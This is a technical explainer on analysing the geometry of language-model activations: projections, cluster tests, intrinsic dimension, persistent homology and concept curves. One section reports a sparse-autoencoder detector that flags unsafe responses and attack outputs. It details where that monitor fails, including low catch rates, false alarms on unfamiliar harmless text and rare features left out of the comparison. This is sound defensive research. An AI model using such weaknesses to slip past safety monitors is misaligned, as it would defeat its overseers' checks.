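Researchers often show clusters in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP. For each prompt, t-SNE converts the distances to all other prompts into probabilities of picking each one as a neighbour. It adjusts the distance scale for each prompt so that the effective number of neighbours matches a chosen value called the perplexity, often about 30. It then moves the points in the plot until their neighbour probabilities closely match the original ones. UMAP links each prompt to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default, with stronger links to closer neighbours. It then pulls linked points together in the plot and pushes other points apart.

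A two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the distances between prompts. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another, while a space of 5,376 dimensions can hold 5,377 such points. If twelve prompts are all equally far apart, a plot must place some of them closer together than others. Both methods also adjust their scale to the local density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look the same size. The distances between separate groups are unreliable too, and setting a low number of neighbours can split a continuous cloud of points into separate clusters.

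In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) use UMAP to plot the features of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Two features related to music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted how close they were. The group therefore adds a second view, called ball mapper, which covers the original cloud with balls of a chosen radius, draws one node per ball, and links two nodes if their balls share points. For features related to everyday objects, UMAP showed two large clusters in the middle layers, while ball mapper showed several smaller ones. These points represent features rather than prompts, but UMAP can distort a cloud of prompts in the same way.

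A two-dimensional plot can still suggest what to check. If one cluster seems to contain only legal questions, a researcher can test whether those prompts are also each other's nearest neighbours before projection. Running a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional coordinates is riskier, because the algorithm can't distinguish real gaps from gaps that the projection created.

### The silhouette score and a circular test

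The silhouette score measures how well a set of cluster labels fits the distances between prompts. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its cluster, and b its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. The prompt's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A prompt whose average distance is 2 to its own cluster and 5 to the nearest other cluster has a score of 0.6. A score near 0 means the prompt fits both clusters about equally well, and a negative score means it is closer to the other cluster. The score of a whole clustering is the average over all prompts.

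No fixed value of the silhouette score indicates real clusters. Suppose two isotropic clusters in 5,376 dimensions have centres 20 standard deviations apart. The clusters hardly overlap along the line between the centres, but variation in the other dimensions dominates the distances between points. The typical distance is 103.7 standard deviations within a cluster and 105.6 between clusters, so the silhouette score is only 0.02. Points spread evenly along a line form no clusters, but k-means with k = 2 cuts the line in half, and the two halves have a silhouette score of 0.63.

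Shuffling the cluster labels is a common but mistaken way to test such a score. On the evenly filled line, shuffling mixes points from both halves, so a and b become almost equal and the score falls to about 0. The original labels would score higher than all of 1,000 shuffles, and a researcher could report a p-value of 0.001 for clusters that don't exist. The test is circular because k-means assigned the original labels by grouping nearby points, while the shuffled labels ignore distance. Shuffling is valid for labels fixed before anyone looked at the activations, such as the month named in each prompt.

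A valid test for labels that come from clustering has to apply the same clustering to data without clusters:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real cloud.
2. Draw the same number of points from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Cluster these points in the same way as the real ones, including any search for the best k, and compute the silhouette score.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the artificial score is at least as high as the real one.

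If 20 of 1,000 artificial clouds reach the real score, the p-value is 21/1,001, or about 0.02. The artificial clouds must have the same covariance as the real one because cutting any elongated cloud across its long axis gives a fairly high score, so an isotropic cloud would be too easy to beat. The test doesn't invert the covariance matrix, so it also works with fewer prompts than dimensions.

Passing the test shows that the cloud differs from a Gaussian one in a way that raises the score. Separate clusters could cause this, but so could a curved arrangement. The test needs an extra step for SAE codes, because codes drawn from a Gaussian, unlike real ones, would have negative activations and almost no exact zeros. One solution is to draw Gaussian activation vectors and encode them with the same SAE before clustering.

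Another way to avoid circularity is to build the clusters from one quantity and test them on another. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) does this with preference data, in which each pair has a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. It clusters the pairs by how often various groups of SAE features fire in the two responses combined. These sums don't show which response was chosen, so two pairs that both contain a refusal can land in the same cluster even if the refusal was chosen in one and rejected in the other.

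Bhalla and colleagues then test whether a group of features is more strongly associated with the chosen responses inside a cluster than outside it. They keep only effects that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data, a lenient check that pure noise would pass half the time. For a stronger check, they train a Llama 3.1 8B model on the preferences and compare its responses before and after. The predictions explain about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed, while those from a version that started from concepts in the prompts explain 58%.

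### Clusters of chat prompts, responses and web text

Jiang and colleagues applied spectral clustering to three kinds of text: user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots; chatbot responses; and texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, scientific abstracts and other documents. They reduced the max-pooled SAE code of each text to a list of active features, then clustered the texts by the Jaccard similarity of their lists. For comparison, they also clustered dense embeddings from a separate OpenAI model built for comparing texts, rather than the raw model activations that their SAE takes as input.

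A language model writes a description of each cluster from its five most distinctive features and its five most central texts. A language model then assigns every text to a cluster using only these descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the fraction of its texts that are assigned back to it. This measure replaces the silhouette score, which can be high even when the clusters aren't useful for exploring a dataset.

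Accuracy was similar for SAE codes and dense embeddings on all three collections, though it generally varied more between SAE clusters than between dense ones. With 50 clusters, random assignment would be about 2% accurate. Among the example SAE clusters of chat prompts that Jiang and colleagues list, accuracy ranged from 0% for "What is the capital of" questions to 100% for requests for films similar to a video game. The dense clusters they list ranged from 6% for simple Python requests to 94% for requests for jokes.

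A score of 0% doesn't prove that the questions about capitals have little in common, because another cluster's description, "Single-topic prompts", fits many of them equally well. Accuracy can also be high without gaps between clusters. If prompts varied smoothly from short to long, a language model could still sort most of them correctly into "short prompts" and "long prompts".

The SAE clusters often reflect the form of a text as well as its subject. Among the chat prompts, one cluster contains "What is" questions in German, and another contains informal greetings in English and Spanish. When Jiang and colleagues clustered film descriptions, the dense embeddings grouped them roughly by genre, while the SAE codes grouped them by wording, such as whether they began with "The story of".

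Because each SAE feature has a label, a researcher can also choose which features the clustering uses. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". The three resulting clusters differed in how the solutions were written:

| Clusters from the chosen SAE features | Accuracy | Clusters from dense embeddings | Accuracy |
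|---|---|---|---|
| Steps marked by "First" and "Then" | 75% | Time, distance and speed | 42% |
| Reasons marked by "so" and "since" | 55% | Costs, purchases and change | 94% |
| Direct calculation | 73% | Counting objects | 98% |

An embedding model that accepts instructions still grouped the solutions by subject when instructed to focus on reasoning style. Jiang and colleagues also found that, in the dense embedding space, the SAE clusters were 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter than random groups of solutions, while the dense clusters were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter. The difference in writing style is therefore faint in the dense embeddings and becomes clear only when the clustering is restricted to features the researchers chose. Because of that choice, the result doesn't show that reasoning style is a major division in the full codes.

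The restriction also worked on 960 news paragraphs that a language model had written to vary in topic, sentiment, time frame and style. Restricted SAE codes recovered each of these properties better than the two embedding methods, which mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic. Real texts are harder, and Jiang and colleagues found no choice of features that recovered the sentiment and emotion labels on Twitter posts.

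One possible cause, which Jiang and colleagues suggest but did not measure, is that an SAE may have many more features for some emotions than for others. For example, it might have 40 features for kinds of sadness and 4 for surprise. If every post activated four features for its emotion, two surprised posts would share all four, but two sad posts with randomly selected features would share 0.4 on average. The sad posts could then split into several clusters before the algorithm separated sadness from surprise. The dense embeddings, which have no such features, also failed to recover the labels, so uneven feature counts can't be the whole explanation. Models fine-tuned to recognise sentiment or emotion do well on these posts.

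### Do neighbours share active features?

Clusters can be useful even without gaps between them. In a 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues use them to divide up the region that safe texts occupy, so that they can flag a text outside it. Their method relies on local sparsity, which means that texts with similar codes also activate mostly the same features. Ordinary sparsity would allow different texts to activate completely different features.

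The paper defines local sparsity by counting the features active in at least one of the safe texts within a given distance of one text. The data are locally sparse if this count is, on average, far below the size of the dictionary. For example, ten texts with 100 random features each from a dictionary of 16,384 would activate about 970 different features in total. If they shared nearly all their features, the total would be little more than 100.

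Chen and colleagues give each cluster its own mask, a list of features to keep. Each mask keeps 200 features, and together the masks cover about 3,000 of the 16,384. The masks overlap only partly, so different regions of the cloud rely on different features. The mask size is a setting, so it doesn't measure how many features a cluster needs.

A better measure is the number of principal components (perpendicular directions, ranked by variance) that account for 90% of the variance. In LLaMA3-8B, this number was 72 for the full codes of all safe texts, compared with a median of 22 within single clusters, counting only each cluster's most frequent features. Some of that drop comes from using fewer features, since one shared feature mask for the whole cloud already reduced the number to 51. In GPT-oss-20B, the shared mask reduced it from 78 to 18 and separate masks for each cluster gave 17.5,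 so most of the reduction didn't depend on dividing the cloud into clusters.

### Scoring a new text by its distance to safe clusters

The detector reads the activation vector at the last token of the model's own response. Its clusters are therefore clusters of responses, although that token can also draw on the prompt. The safe data are about 206,000 responses to mathematics problems, coding tasks, general questions and the harmless parts of safety benchmarks. The method has five steps:

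1. Encode every safe response with the SAE, and divide the codes into clusters with k-means. LLaMA3-8B has 100 clusters.
2. Count how often each feature is active in the whole safe set, and keep only the most frequent ones, 400 for LLaMA3-8B.
3. For a new response, find the nearest cluster centre by Euclidean distance over all the features.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the new code and that centre over the kept features.
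5. Flag the response if the sum exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose there are four features, the first three are kept, and the cluster centres are (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 4). A new code (2, 4, 0, 1) is 3.3 from the first centre and 5.7 from the second, so the detector compares it with the first. The code's score is |2 − 3| + |4 − 1| + |0 − 0| = 4. Most of the score comes from feature 2, which is also active at the centre, but much less strongly.

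Chen and colleagues prove that the number of safe examples needed to estimate such a detector grows in proportion to the number of features that vary within a cluster, but only with the logarithm of the dictionary size. The proof doesn't account for errors in finding the clusters. It also doesn't show that unsafe responses lie far from the centres, which only an experiment can establish.

The tests covered harmful requests, hateful language and eight kinds of attack designed to make a model misbehave. The table gives the AUROC for separating unsafe responses from safe ones. The learned-mask method trains a mask for each cluster and measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the response with that mask applied. The Mahalanobis method models raw activations with one Gaussian, and the Gaussian mixture method models them with several. The probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples.

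| Model | Shared mask | Learned masks | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 |

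The shared-mask method is the best unsupervised method on Ministral and LLaMA3, but the Gaussian mixture beats it on the other four models. AUROC also understates the practical gap between the shared-mask method and the probe. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, the shared-mask method catches 46% of unsafe responses on LLaMA3-8B, compared with 41% for Mahalanobis distance and about 90% for the probe.

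The results only partly support the claim that local sparsity makes detection possible. The shared mask reached an average AUROC of 0.904 over the five larger models. Giving each cluster its own mask of frequent features, which follows the idea of local sparsity more closely, reduced the average to 0.790. Learned masks raised it back to 0.909, but the Gaussian mixture reached 0.903 without an SAE. Using no mask made no difference on LLaMA3-8B but lowered the AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B.

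### Which features fire and how strongly

To test how the distance formula affects the results, Chen and colleagues ran k-means with three different distances and kept the scoring rule the same. Of the three, only Hamming distance ignores activation strengths.

| Model | Hamming | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.914 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.860 | 0.914 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.902 | 0.882 | 0.915 |
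| GPT-oss-20B | 0.897 | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.731 | 0.776 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.759 | 0.748 | 0.745 |

L2 did best on four of the five larger models, but its lead over Hamming distance on GPT-oss-20B was only 0.003. These are single runs, and the L2 result for GPT-oss-20B also used a smaller mask than the others, so small differences mean little.

For each cluster, Chen and colleagues listed the kept features that were active in more than half of the safe responses, and did the same for the unsafe ones. The two lists were nearly identical, with a median Jaccard similarity of at least 0.94 in every model. For LLaMA3-8B, 67 features were on both lists, summed over all clusters, and five were on only one. They conclude that unsafe responses differ mainly in how strongly the shared features fire, which may explain why strength matters. But the mask keeps only features that are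 frequent in safe responses, so a rare feature that fires on instructions for making a bomb, for example, would probably be missing from the comparison.

### Unfamiliar texts and unsafe texts

The detector learns its clusters without unsafe examples, but Chen and colleagues used unsafe examples to choose the settings for it and for the baselines. The number of clusters made a large difference on Ministral, where the AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters, but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. Someone without unsafe examples would have had no direct way to know that 50 was best.

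Distance from the safe clusters also measures how unfamiliar a response is, whether or not it is dangerous. Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets that were absent from the safe training data: a sentence-completion test and a set of ordinary requests for help. The AUROC of the shared-mask method fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, which means the harmless responses as a whole tended to score as more suspicious than the unsafe ones.

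The clusters help correct this. Each model has between 50 and 200 clusters, but 2 to 9 of them contain half of the unsafe responses. Half of the unfamiliar harmless responses fall into 1 to 3 clusters, and these are never the clusters that hold most of the unsafe responses. Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe responses and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. This raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. With about ten labelled examples of each kind, it still reached 0.730 to 0.892.

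One per cent of the unsafe responses is about 3,000 examples, so the corrected detector is no longer unsupervised. The harmless responses in the final test also came from the same two datasets as the labelled ones. A third kind of unfamiliar but harmless text could fall into other clusters and still cause false alarms.

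## Dimension, loops and curves in clouds of prompts

Clustering can miss structure in a cloud of prompts. If the prompts for the twelve months lie on a ring, with December next to January, a clustering algorithm will cut the ring into arcs without showing that they form a closed loop. To find such shapes, researchers estimate how many dimensions a cloud has, test it for loops, or vary one quantity in small steps and look at the path the activation vectors trace.

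### Two ways to count dimensions

The effective number of dimensions D, also called the participation ratio, is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's principal axes. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6²/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions but counts as two-dimensional, because one direction has two thirds of the variance.

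The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each prompt to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume within a distance r grows as rᵈ. In high dimensions, a slightly larger ball therefore has room for a second neighbour, so r₂ is usually only a little larger than r₁. If the points are about equally dense around each prompt, half of the ratios r₂/r₁ exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 in a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, so the estimate from N prompts is

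d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

Suppose four prompts have ratios of 1.5, 1.25, 1.6 and 1.2. The logarithms are 0.41, 0.22, 0.47 and 0.18, which add up to 1.28, so the estimated dimension is 4/1.28, or about 3.1. With N prompts, the relative error is about 1/√N, which is about 50% for four prompts and 3% for 1,000.

Either measure can be larger than the other, because the participation ratio depends on the overall spread of the cloud, while TwoNN depends on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbors.

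| Cloud | Participation ratio | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly over a flat disk | 2 | 2 |
| Points at random positions on a circle | 2 | 1 |
| Two ten-dimensional clusters, 40 standard deviations apart | 1.05 | 10 |

A point on a circle can move only forwards or backwards along it, but the whole circle spans a plane. The gap between the two clusters accounts for nearly all of the variance, although each cluster varies in ten directions.

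TwoNN can also fail on a designed prompt set. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle, each would have two nearest neighbours at the same distance. Every ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0, so the estimate would be infinite. The participation ratio of the same twelve points would be 2.

### How the size of the neighbourhood changes the estimate

TwoNN is sensitive to noise because it depends on very short distances. GRIDE generalises it by comparing the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its (k/2)-th. The ratio is roughly 2^(1/d), where d is the dimension. Increasing k gives the dimension at a larger scale.

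The choice of k can reverse a comparison. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026 preprint, *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*) compared 10,000 passages ending in a noun with 10,000 ending in a preposition, using last-token vectors from Qwen3-8B. With k = 128, the nouns had a clearly higher dimension in nearly every layer. The noun passages ended in more than 2,600 different words, but the preposition passages ended in only about 43. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

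The reason is that passages ending in the same word tend to lie close together. If N passages end in n different words, each word has m = N/n passages. When k is smaller than m, all k neighbours can share the final word, so the estimate measures how one word varies with its context. When k/2 is at least m, both of the neighbours that GRIDE uses must end in a different word, so the estimate measures how different words are arranged. The change from one to the other begins at n = N/k, which is about 78 words for 10,000 passages and k = 128. The original comparison used fewer prepositions than this and far more nouns, so it compared two different quantities.

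Osman and colleagues tested the formula with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns. The switch came at the predicted point at all six values of k, from 16 to 512, and in seven other models. Adding nouns lowered the estimate until the switch, then raised it until it levelled off. The assumption behind the formula holds best in early and middle layers, where nearly all of the closest m − 1 neighbours end in the same word. In the last layers, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets.

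Chat prompts that all end with the same marker avoid this problem, but they could form groups in other ways. For example, 1,000 prompts might come from 50 templates, with 20 prompts each. If prompts from one template cluster as tightly as passages ending in the same word, the estimate would describe variation within a template at k = 16 and differences between templates at k = 64.

### Dimension across layers

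Many studies find that the intrinsic dimension rises in the first part of a model, peaks somewhere in the middle and then falls. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) looked for this pattern in 28 open models. The study gave the models multiple-choice questions and estimated the dimension of the last-token vectors with GRIDE, TwoNN and an older nearest-neighbour method. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, although the vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

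The peak was clearest in the outputs of the feed-forward parts, while the dimension changed more gradually in the residual stream. A study of residual stream vectors could therefore find a much weaker peak than a study of feed-forward outputs from the same model.

Joshi and colleagues also predicted the answer from the residual stream at each layer, by comparing it with the model's stored vector for each vocabulary entry. For many models, accuracy rose sharply at or just after the peak in dimension. This suggests that the cloud spreads out while the model combines information and contracts once it has selected an answer, though they stress that the evidence is only a correlation. In arithmetic tests on larger Pythia models, accuracy began to rise after a low point in the dimension of the residual stream, so a peak does not generally indicate that the model has selected an answer.

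The dimension is also a poor guide to how well a model performs. In the Llama family, models with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this relation varied widely between datasets. The relation disappeared when Joshi and colleagues considered all models that performed above the baseline. Adding worked examples to the prompt usually lowered the last-layer dimension. Prompts that start with the same examples share more text, which might by itself make their vectors more alike.

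Osman and colleagues found the mid-layer peak both when k was small enough that a passage's neighbours all ended in the same word as it did and when k was large enough to include passages ending in other words, so the number of different final words does not fully explain the peak. Near the value of k where other words began to appear, a second, sharper peak emerged in the late layers. Passages ending in the same word spread apart in those layers, so more of the k neighbours ended in other words. A researcher who used only one value of k could easily mistake this second peak for a new stage of processing.

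The absolute dimension estimates may be unreliable. Osman and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Schulte and Rügamer, which argues from theory and experiments that common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. Comparing layers with the same prompts and the same k is probably safer than claiming that a cloud has exactly 12 dimensions.

### How persistent homology finds loops

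A dimension estimate cannot distinguish a ring from a line, since both are one-dimensional. Persistent homology can, because it records which points connect and which loops form as the permitted distance between neighbours grows. It starts with a ball around every point and increases the diameter ε of all the balls together:

1. At ε = 0, every point is a separate component.
2. When two points are at most ε apart, their balls touch and an edge connects them. If they were in different components, the components merge.
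3. When edges form a closed path around an empty region, a loop appears.
4. When three points are all within ε of each other, a triangle fills the space between them. A loop ends when triangles fill it completely.

For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1 start as four components. At ε = 1, the sides connect them into one component and form a loop. At ε = 1.41, the diagonals connect opposite corners and triangles fill the square, so the loop ends. The loop's bar runs from 1 to 1.41. The cloud's barcode is the full list of such bars for components and loops.

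A long bar is better evidence of a ring than a short one, because the loops that random points produce usually close soon after they appear. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a loop would appear at ε = 0.52, when neighbouring months connect, and close at ε = 1.73, when the first triangles cover the centre.

Persistent homology still depends on the distance formula and the choice of points. If three consecutive months were removed from the ring, the loop would not form until ε = 1.73, the width of the gap. The triangles would fill in the loop at the same value, so the method would not detect it.

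### Barcodes during fine-tuning

In the preprint *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) applied persistent homology to four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters during fine-tuning. They trained the models on human-preferred responses meant to be helpful, harmless, or a mixture of both. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, so the study shows how existing representations shift, not how they first form.

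At each saved stage of training, Malhotra and colleagues ran three sets of 250 prompts and took last-token vectors from five evenly spaced layers. Each combination of prompt set and layer gave a cloud of 250 points. From each cloud, they drew 64 random subsamples of 160 points, computed a barcode for each, and reduced it to 41 summary numbers, including the number of bars, their average length and the entropy of their lengths. Because two subsamples share about 102 points on average, they averaged the 64 summaries instead of counting them as independent observations.

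They measured how fast the clouds changed by comparing the loop barcodes from consecutive stages. The clouds changed fastest early in training, between steps 5 and 20 in the three models for which they list the timing. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, the change was more concentrated in the first third of training than chance would explain. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave the same pattern in the three models tested.

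Some of the individual summaries mean little on their own, as a comparison with random points shows. An isotropic Gaussian cloud of the same size produced about 238 loops, although it has no structure. The entropy of its component bars was about 5.07. With 160 points there are 159 mergers, so the entropy can be at most ln 159 ≈ 5.07, which it reaches when every bar has the same length. Random points come close to this maximum because in high dimensions they are all nearly the same distance apart. The fine-tuned models had similar entropies, so entropy alone could not distinguish their activations from noise.

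Simpler measurements also detected the early change. The cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points all shifted at the same time. In the Gemma model, the centre and total variance settled by about step 35, while the loop barcodes kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology detects changes that the simpler measurements miss. But some of the continuing change could come from short-lived loops like those found in random points, since small movements of the points would alter them.

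The barcodes did little to predict behaviour. In three of the models, refusals of harmful prompts stayed at about 2–3% throughout training, although the clouds changed. In the fourth, Phi-3, refusals rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training goal. Phi-3 was the only model previously trained to follow instructions, so a large early change in the barcode did not by itself mean that the model would refuse more often. The group didn't test whether the 41 numbers predicted refusals or any other behaviour.

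In five of nine cases, the barcodes changed fastest one checkpoint before the models' next-token probabilities did. In the other four, both changed fastest at the same checkpoint. Checkpoints were only five steps apart, and one checkpoint is the smallest lead the test could detect.

The evidence that different training goals produce different shapes is also limited. During the early burst, the three goals were statistically indistinguishable in all three models with repeated runs. The reported differences at the end of training come from one run per goal, so some could be chance variation between runs.

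### Days, dates and years

Designed prompt sets have given clearer shapes than broad mixtures of prompts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that vary one quantity and took the last-token vectors from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors for 420 prompts that combined a time with a day of the week formed a circle with the days in order, as Engels and colleagues had reported in 2024. The vectors for temperatures and ages lay along simple curves, and those for 199 prompts of the form "The date is [year]" lay along a helix.

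The order of the days around the circle is strong evidence that the model represents the week as a cycle. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, and only one matches the calendar. A researcher who tries many layers and projections is more likely to find that order by chance. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so a chance match is far less likely.

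Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the circle affects the model's output. They shifted one prompt's activation vector in small steps from the average for one day to the average for the next, then asked the model "What day is it?" Its probabilities moved smoothly from the first day to the second. Similar shifts along the temperature curve changed the model's description of the weather. The curves therefore contain information that the model uses.

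The shape depends on which properties vary across the prompts. Bhalla and colleagues used about 900 colour codes and found a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. Modell and colleagues (2025) varied colours by hue and found a closed curve that bends like the seam of a baseball. Dates of the year and years of the twentieth century showed similar bends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their plots. Descriptions of years as a helix and as a seam can both be accurate, because the prompts, the model and the three dimensions chosen for the plot can all affect how a curve looks.

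### A curve for counting characters

The most thoroughly tested curve comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how it determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line, how long lines usually are and whether the next word will fit.

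In one study, researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, then averaged the layer 2 activation vectors of all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components accounted for 95% of their variance. The curve is locally one-dimensional, since only the count varies along it, but it spans about six dimensions overall.

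Averaging removed most of the variation unrelated to the count, so this result doesn't mean that six dimensions contain 95% of the variation in the original activations. For single tokens, estimates of the count were less precise, typically off by about five characters.

A linear readout explained 98.5% of the variation in the count but would not have revealed the curve. Such a readout works whenever the count increases steadily in some direction, even if the points also bend in several others.

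Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve with two interventions. In one, they deleted the subspace containing the curve from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token should have been a line break, but hardly changed otherwise. Deleting a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect.

In the second intervention, they changed the count directly. One prompt had lines of 50 characters and had reached character 42, and the next word needed ten more characters. The correct choice was therefore a line break. For an activation vector a, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count c:

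a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The word would fit if the count were 40 or lower. This substitution, made at the last two tokens in three early layers, changed the model's line-break prediction even when the group altered only the six dimensions of the curve. They also adjusted the count at the second-to-last token to keep the text consistent. This result is stronger evidence than a plot, because the curve could have been a by-product that the model never used.

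The model uses the curve's shape to detect the end of a line. At each line break, it also represents the width of the line on a second curve. In some attention heads, the learned weights rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then strongest just before the line is full. If the values lay on a straight line through the origin, linear operations could only stretch them, so the match could not peak at a fixed distance from the end.

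The readout position matters here because the model represents the line width only at line breaks. A study that read activations at ordinary words would not find the line-width curve.

Several attention heads build the character-count curve together. The outputs of each first-layer head lie almost along a straight line, but the sum of these outputs forms a curve. Five of these heads explain 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads from the first two layers explain 97%. Gurnee and colleagues used this knowledge to mislead the model by inserting the characters "@@", which mark a position in records of code changes. The insertion drew the attention of some counting heads away from the previous line break and made the model less likely to predict a new one.

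### Ripples and misleading distances

On a curve that bends through several dimensions, the points for two distant values can be closer together than the points for two moderately distant ones. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for somewhat more distant counts have negative cosine similarity, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again.

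A small example uses the twelve months. Suppose that a month at angle θ on the calendar has the vector

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) / √2.

The cosine similarity of two months separated by an angle Δ is then (cos Δ + cos 2Δ)/2. January and April are 90° apart and have a similarity of −0.5, while January and July are 180° apart and have a similarity of 0. The corresponding distances are 1.73 and 1.41, so January is closer to July than to April.

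Ringing can arise without a rule for counting. Gurnee and colleagues started with points around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and found the same ripples when they compressed the points into five dimensions while preserving the similarities as well as possible. The compression keeps the slowest waves around the circle and drops the faster ones, which would have cancelled the unwanted similarities between distant points. If the similarity between months depends only on their distance on the calendar, these waves are also the principal components. A plot of one pair of components can therefore show a clean circle while the full curve ripples through other dimensions.

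### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent the same curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features reconstructs the whole curve. In shattering, each feature covers a separate stretch, where the others are inactive. In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, with several active at each point.

For example, three decoder directions 120° apart can exactly reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1, with at most two active at once. The codes are (1.15, 0.58, 0) for the point at 30°, (1, 1, 0) for the point at 60° and (0, 0, 1) for the point at 240°. The first two codes are 0.45 apart, compared with 0.52 for the points themselves, and the last two are 1.73 apart, compared with 2. Sharing a few features thus keeps the codes of nearby points close together, whereas the codes from 20 features firing one at a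 time lost the order around the circle.

To test when each pattern occurs, Bhalla and colleagues generated artificial data in 128 dimensions. They used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and flat disks, with six versions of each. Every data point was the sum of positions on four of these 48 shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 active features per point, and measured how well a few features could reconstruct each shape.

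The SAE captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, it split shapes between unrelated groups of features, and with many more, it used redundant ones. That optimum is surprisingly low, because capturing four of these shapes at once would take about ten features on average. With only one feature per shape, even the best setting probably fell well short of complete capture.

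Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and analyzed the SAEs that explained at least 85% of the variance. None of the designs produced compact capture. Reconstruction of a curve kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the curve needs, which indicates dilution. In most SAEs, some features for calendar years responded to the last digit and others to the decade, so dates ten years apart could share more features than dates five years apart.

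In this model, the features of SAEs with different designs matched poorly when compared one by one, but the SAEs agreed much more closely when Bhalla and colleagues compared only the activations for points on a particular curve. This fits the earlier finding in GPT-2 that unstable features span subspaces that reappear across training runs. Different SAEs can divide a curve in different places and still preserve its shape.

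### Finding the features that share a curve

If many features cover one curve, a researcher has to find the whole group before the curve becomes visible. Comparing decoder directions may not reveal the group, because features for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Correlating activations can also miss it, because features that cover different stretches may rarely fire together. If two such features are each active on 10% of tokens but fire together on only 0.1%, their correlation is −0.1, which is close to the zero expected of unrelated features.

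Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnetism. It records each feature as s = 1 if active and s = −1 if inactive, and gives each pattern of features a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. For two features alone,

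J = ¼ ln[P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only first) × P(only second))].

In the example, J = ¼ ln[(0.001 × 0.801) / (0.099 × 0.099)] = −0.63. If the features were independent, they would fire together on 1% of tokens and J would be 0. J therefore shows an exclusion that is barely visible in the correlation.

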